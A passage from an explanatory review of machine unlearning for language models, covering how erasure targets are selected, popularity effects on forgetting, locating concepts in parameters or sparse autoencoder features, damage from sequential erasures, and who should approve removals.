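In every pipeline so far, someone enters a name, such as "biosecurity", "Stephen King" or "cat", and a program writes or finds the data. Choosing the names is a separate task. CONFS takes about 14 minutes to build a forget set for one author and erase that author from the model, so one machine could process about 3,000 authors a month. Someone would still have to supply the names, and the model would have to remain usable after that many erasures.

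### The rules in use

Experts chose the hazards in WMDP by working through threat models. Image researchers often picked objects and celebrities that a classifier could recognise. ConceptGuard's two reviewers merged tagged examples of harmful text into 68 concepts.

For RWKU, Jin and colleagues used a rule that a program could follow. They took a published ranking of the most famous people of all time, linked each name to its Wikipedia page and kept the 200 people with the most page views. The rule suits a benchmark, which needs targets that many models have learned about. Three families of models reproduced text about these people more accurately than text from little-viewed pages. But the rule is a poor guide to what a company should erase, because the public often has the strongest reasons to ask about the most famous people.

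Later papers narrow the choice further. Sondej and colleagues erase only the first ten people in RWKU's order, as does *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Other teams reuse the targets of earlier papers.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used nearly the opposite rule. It avoided universally known subjects and picked five niche historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas, because facts about them have fewer connections to other knowledge. That makes experiments easier to control, but it may make erasure look more precise than it would be for a better-connected subject.

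A company could also wait for requests from people and rights holders. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* that such requests arrive at different times, so the company can't handle them all at once. Relying on requests favours people who know that a model has learned something about them and have the means to complain.

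### Whether popular facts are harder to forget

If popular facts respond differently to erasure, results on famous targets won't apply to private people. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference in *Anatomy of Unlearning* with a dataset called DUAL. They started with 57,000 facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, and scored each fact's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages linked to its two entities. They then removed facts whose questions were ambiguous or that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 couldn't answer, which left 28,600.

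They then erased either the most or the least popular 5% of the facts about cities, once from the released model and once from a copy they had fine-tuned on all the DUAL questions. Each cell gives the word overlap with the correct answers, first for the target facts and then for facts the model should keep.

| Model and target | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
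| Released model, rare facts | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.78 | 0.45 / 0.79 |
| Released model, popular facts | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned model, rare facts | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.35 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.99 | 0.43 / 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned model, popular facts | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.21 / 0.73 | 0.22 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.85 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are substantially harder to erase, but the results in the table are mixed. The released model got better at the popular facts it was supposed to forget. The fine-tuned model forgot popular facts more thoroughly than rare ones, but lost more of its other knowledge in the process.

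The improvement in the released model is surprising, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answers. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the erasure acts as further training on familiar facts. A change in the wording of the model's answers could also raise a word-overlap score. The table covers only one learning rate, and both models collapsed at high enough rates.

*The Silence of the Facts* (2026), by the same team, ranks 11,600 facts by page views and reports a similar loss. After gradient ascent on the most popular tenth, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 41% on the facts it should have kept, compared with 87% after gradient ascent on the rarest tenth. But before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model had scored only 0.05 on the rarest 15% of facts and 0.54 on the most popular 15%. It therefore learned most of the rare facts during fine-tuning, and recently learned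 facts may be easier to remove however popular they are.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) avoided this problem in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and repeated one group ten times as often as the others. When they erased people's employers by gradient ascent, accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both frequent and infrequent biographies. But when the test was to complete a biography, the smallest model was still about 20 percentage points more accurate on the frequent group. Less frequent facts were also easier to erase from OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public.

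Frequency therefore seems to make clean removal harder, though a test with direct questions may not reveal it. The difficulty also depends on the kind of fact. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), NPO reduced one model's score on questions about names from 51.0% to 1.7%, but the score on questions about parents and family was still 31.0%. A selector that ranked targets only by popularity would not account for this difference.

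### Reading concepts from the parameters

A program could also look inside the model for concepts to erase. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) came closest to this in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. Each layer of a language model contains a block, called an MLP, whose output o is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$o=\sum_j m_j v_j$$

The weights m_j depend on the text, but the vectors v_j are part of the model's parameters. The model uses a matrix E to turn its final activations into token scores. Multiplying a vector by this matrix gives Ev_j, which shows how strongly the vector promotes each token. One vector in Llama 2 promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "wand" and "Ministry", so it seems to represent Harry Potter.

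Llama 2 and OLMo each have 352,256 such vectors in their 7-billion-parameter versions. Hong and colleagues narrowed them down in four steps:

1. **Discard weak candidates.** They ranked the vectors in each layer by their average token score and dropped 30%.
2. **Score the rest.** GPT-4 read the 200 most promoted tokens for each vector and rated from 0 to 1 how clearly they pointed to a specialised topic.
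3. **Review by hand.** The researchers read the lists that scored above 0.85 and kept those with a clear, specific concept. This left 130 vectors in Llama 2 and 245 in OLMo.
4. **Damage the vector.** They added random noise to each vector and asked the model ten questions about its concept, along with questions about five other concepts. They kept the vector only if the answers about its own concept changed much more than the others.

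The final list has 285 vectors, 105 from Llama 2 and 180 from OLMo. The noise test is strong evidence that these vectors matter to each model's knowledge of the concepts. Each concept therefore also comes with a place in the model to edit.

But the search finds concepts that the model stores conveniently, whether or not anyone should remove them. Netflix and the Olympic Games are on the list along with heroin and Nazism. GPT-4 had instructions to assess how specialised the topic was, with no mention of harm, privacy or ownership. The list is also incomplete, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may spread its knowledge of a concept over many vectors. They outline a version that needs less manual review, but it starts from keywords for a topic, so someone has to name the topic first.

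### Features that need contrasting text

Later work mostly uses features from sparse autoencoders instead of single vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable subject. PISCES, the method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), uses such features to edit a model's parameters.

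Ordinary sparse autoencoder features work poorly for narrow targets. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) found in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that removing these features damaged retained knowledge almost as much as the target knowledge. They explain that a sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations as accurately as possible, which rewards capturing whatever varies most. In one model, the three strongest directions in the background text had about 329 times as much energy (a measure of spread) as the three strongest left in the forget text after the background directions were removed.

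Their method, SCALPEL, therefore trains the autoencoder on contrasts. A language model paraphrases each forget item, and training encourages paraphrases about the same target to share features that retain text lacks. SCALPEL then scores each feature q for a target G:

$$s_q(G)=\frac{\mu_q(G)}{\mu_q(\text{background})+\varepsilon}$$

where μ_q is the feature's average activation on a set of texts and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a feature averages 0.8 on text about the *Vasa* and 0.1 on other text, it scores about 8. SCALPEL subtracts the high-scoring features while the model runs and doesn't change the model's parameters.

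Computing this score requires text about the *Vasa*, so the method can't propose the ship as a target. Suslik and colleagues likewise select features by comparing the tokens in their forget and retain sentences, and a language model then checks that the tokens match the concept. For image generators, *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) finds features from prompts that already contain the target.

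A program could instead have a language model label every feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, much as GPT-4 labelled vectors for Hong and colleagues. If Zehavi and colleagues are right about what these autoencoders learn, the list would be mainly broad subjects and miss most private individuals.

No published system appears to propose its own targets, build the datasets, erase the concepts and test the result. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) removes private information from an AI agent's parameters and external memory together, so that neither can restore what was removed from the other. Despite the name, someone else decides what the agent should forget.

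### What a selector would have to decide

The easiest step to automate is checking whether the model knows the concept. A program can do this by asking the model questions, as Borisiuk and colleagues did for DUAL. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) notes that a model may need no unlearning for examples it has barely memorised, because it already behaves as if it had never trained on them. For hazardous subjects, the program would need to use adversarial prompts as well as direct questions.

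Deciding whether removal is worth the loss is harder. Sondej and Yang calculated the change that would make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, and found that it also suppressed the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. A selector could run this kind of calculation before erasing anything, but it would still need a rule for how much damage is acceptable.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make the need for such a rule explicit in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. An erasure passes only if

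$$V\le\epsilon,\qquad Q\ge\eta,\qquad D\le\kappa$$

where V is the target's remaining influence, Q is the model's performance on what it should keep, and D is the change in its other behaviour. A program can measure V, Q and D. The thresholds ε, η and κ, which the survey says to fix before judging the result, depend on how bad it would be for the knowledge to survive and how much the lost abilities matter to users.

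The selector would also have to set the boundary of each concept, which *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate problem from choosing an erasure method. If a model has learned that Anna is Maria's mother and Maria is Karl's mother, deleting the statement that Anna is Karl's grandmother achieves little, because the model can infer it from the other two facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that removing one family relationship so that it can't be inferred can require removing more than ten other facts, and that no method it tested succeeded.

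*Making LLMs Truly Forget* selects the supporting facts automatically. It represents the facts as a network, weights each link by the model's confidence in it, and looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal stops the model from inferring the target. But for Anna's request, that set might include the fact that Maria is Karl's mother, which Maria may not want deleted.

### How one erasure affects the next

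Several studies show that damage to a model accumulates as more is erased from it. Jin and colleagues found that erasing many people together was much harder than erasing one and could make the model collapse. Zhang, Wei and colleagues report in *Rotation Control Unlearning* that existing methods also make a model progressively less useful as requests arrive one after another.

The longest test of this kind is in *FIT to Forget* (2026), by Xu, Du and colleagues, who processed up to 300 requests in sequence. GPT-4o wrote 600 short texts containing personal information, copyright-style material or harmful content such as rumours. The team trained models on all of them and then erased about half. A reference model trained only on the other half. They measured forgetting with

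$$\text{forget degree}=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}}-1\right|\right)$$

where F combines three measures of how well the erased model reproduces the forget items, and F_ref is the same quantity for the reference model. If F_ref is 0.20 and F is 0.15, the score is 0.75. If F is 0, the score is also 0, because even a model that has never seen an item will get some of its words right. Retain utility uses the same formula on the retain set. The table gives forget degree and then retain utility for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. FIT is the team's own method.

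| Method | After 60 requests | After 300 requests | MMLU after 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 66.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.4% |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 62.2% |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4% |
| NPO with a penalty for drift | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2% |
| PISCES | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 25.6% |
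| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6% |

Gradient ascent had destroyed the model by the 60th request. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had completely collapsed only by the 180th. With NPO, MMLU accuracy was still 58.4% when retain utility had fallen to 0.09.

FIT limits accumulating damage in three ways. It filters out passages that repeat earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher erasure method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most to that request. The filter has to distinguish repeated passages from merely similar ones, because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" are nearly identical sentences about different people. So when a passage closely resembles an earlier request, FIT measures how much removing the passage changes the model's loss on the new request, and keeps it if the change is large.

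Removing the filter lowered the final scores from 0.73 and 0.71 to 0.66 and 0.63, and using one fixed erasure method lowered them to 0.14 and 0.07. A selector that produces a long list would therefore need to do more than remove duplicates.

These results may be too optimistic for real concepts, because the models had only just learned the invented texts. *PULSE*, a test for models that handle both text and images, found that erasure methods often work on knowledge from fine-tuning but work less well on knowledge from pretraining. Nobody has shown that a language model can lose 300 whole subjects in a row and remain useful.

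FIT also considers an attacker who tries to make a company's model collapse by flooding the company with requests. An automatic selector with loose criteria could cause the same collapse by accident.

### Who should decide

In their survey, Xu and colleagues distinguish three roles. A requester asks for a removal, an authorising party approves it, and an operator carries it out. One party may fill several roles, and a fully automatic selector would fill at least the first two.

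There is a strong case for automating the requester's role. People can't ask a company to remove details they don't know its model has learned, but a program could question the model about thousands of people and report what it reveals. A program can also search more widely than researchers, who have repeatedly chosen Harry Potter. No team could read the token lists for 700,000 vectors without automated scoring of the kind Hong and colleagues did with GPT-4.

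Approving a concept for erasure requires judgements about harm and ownership that none of these methods provides. Whether a concept is harmful depends on how it is used. Hong and colleagues list opioids among their sensitive concepts, but a model that knew nothing about opioids couldn't explain how to recognise an overdose. A model that could no longer discuss Nazism would lose much of its knowledge of twentieth-century history. Ownership can't be determined from the parameters, since a model may recite a licensed song and a public-domain poem equally well.

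The public interest can also outweigh a valid personal request. Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception for freedom of expression and information, so a politician can't necessarily have a bribery conviction erased. Official bodies disagree about how privacy law applies to these models. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court later set the decision aside.

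These objections don't apply equally to every target. If a company has already decided that its model should never reveal private people's home addresses or bank account numbers, a program could reasonably approve those removals by itself, because a mistake would do users little harm. Before the company erases a whole subject, a person with the authority to refuse should see the proposed boundary and the predicted damage. A wrong decision is hard to undo once many more erasures have followed it. The company could restore a copy of the model from before the mistake, but it would then have to repeat every later erasure.
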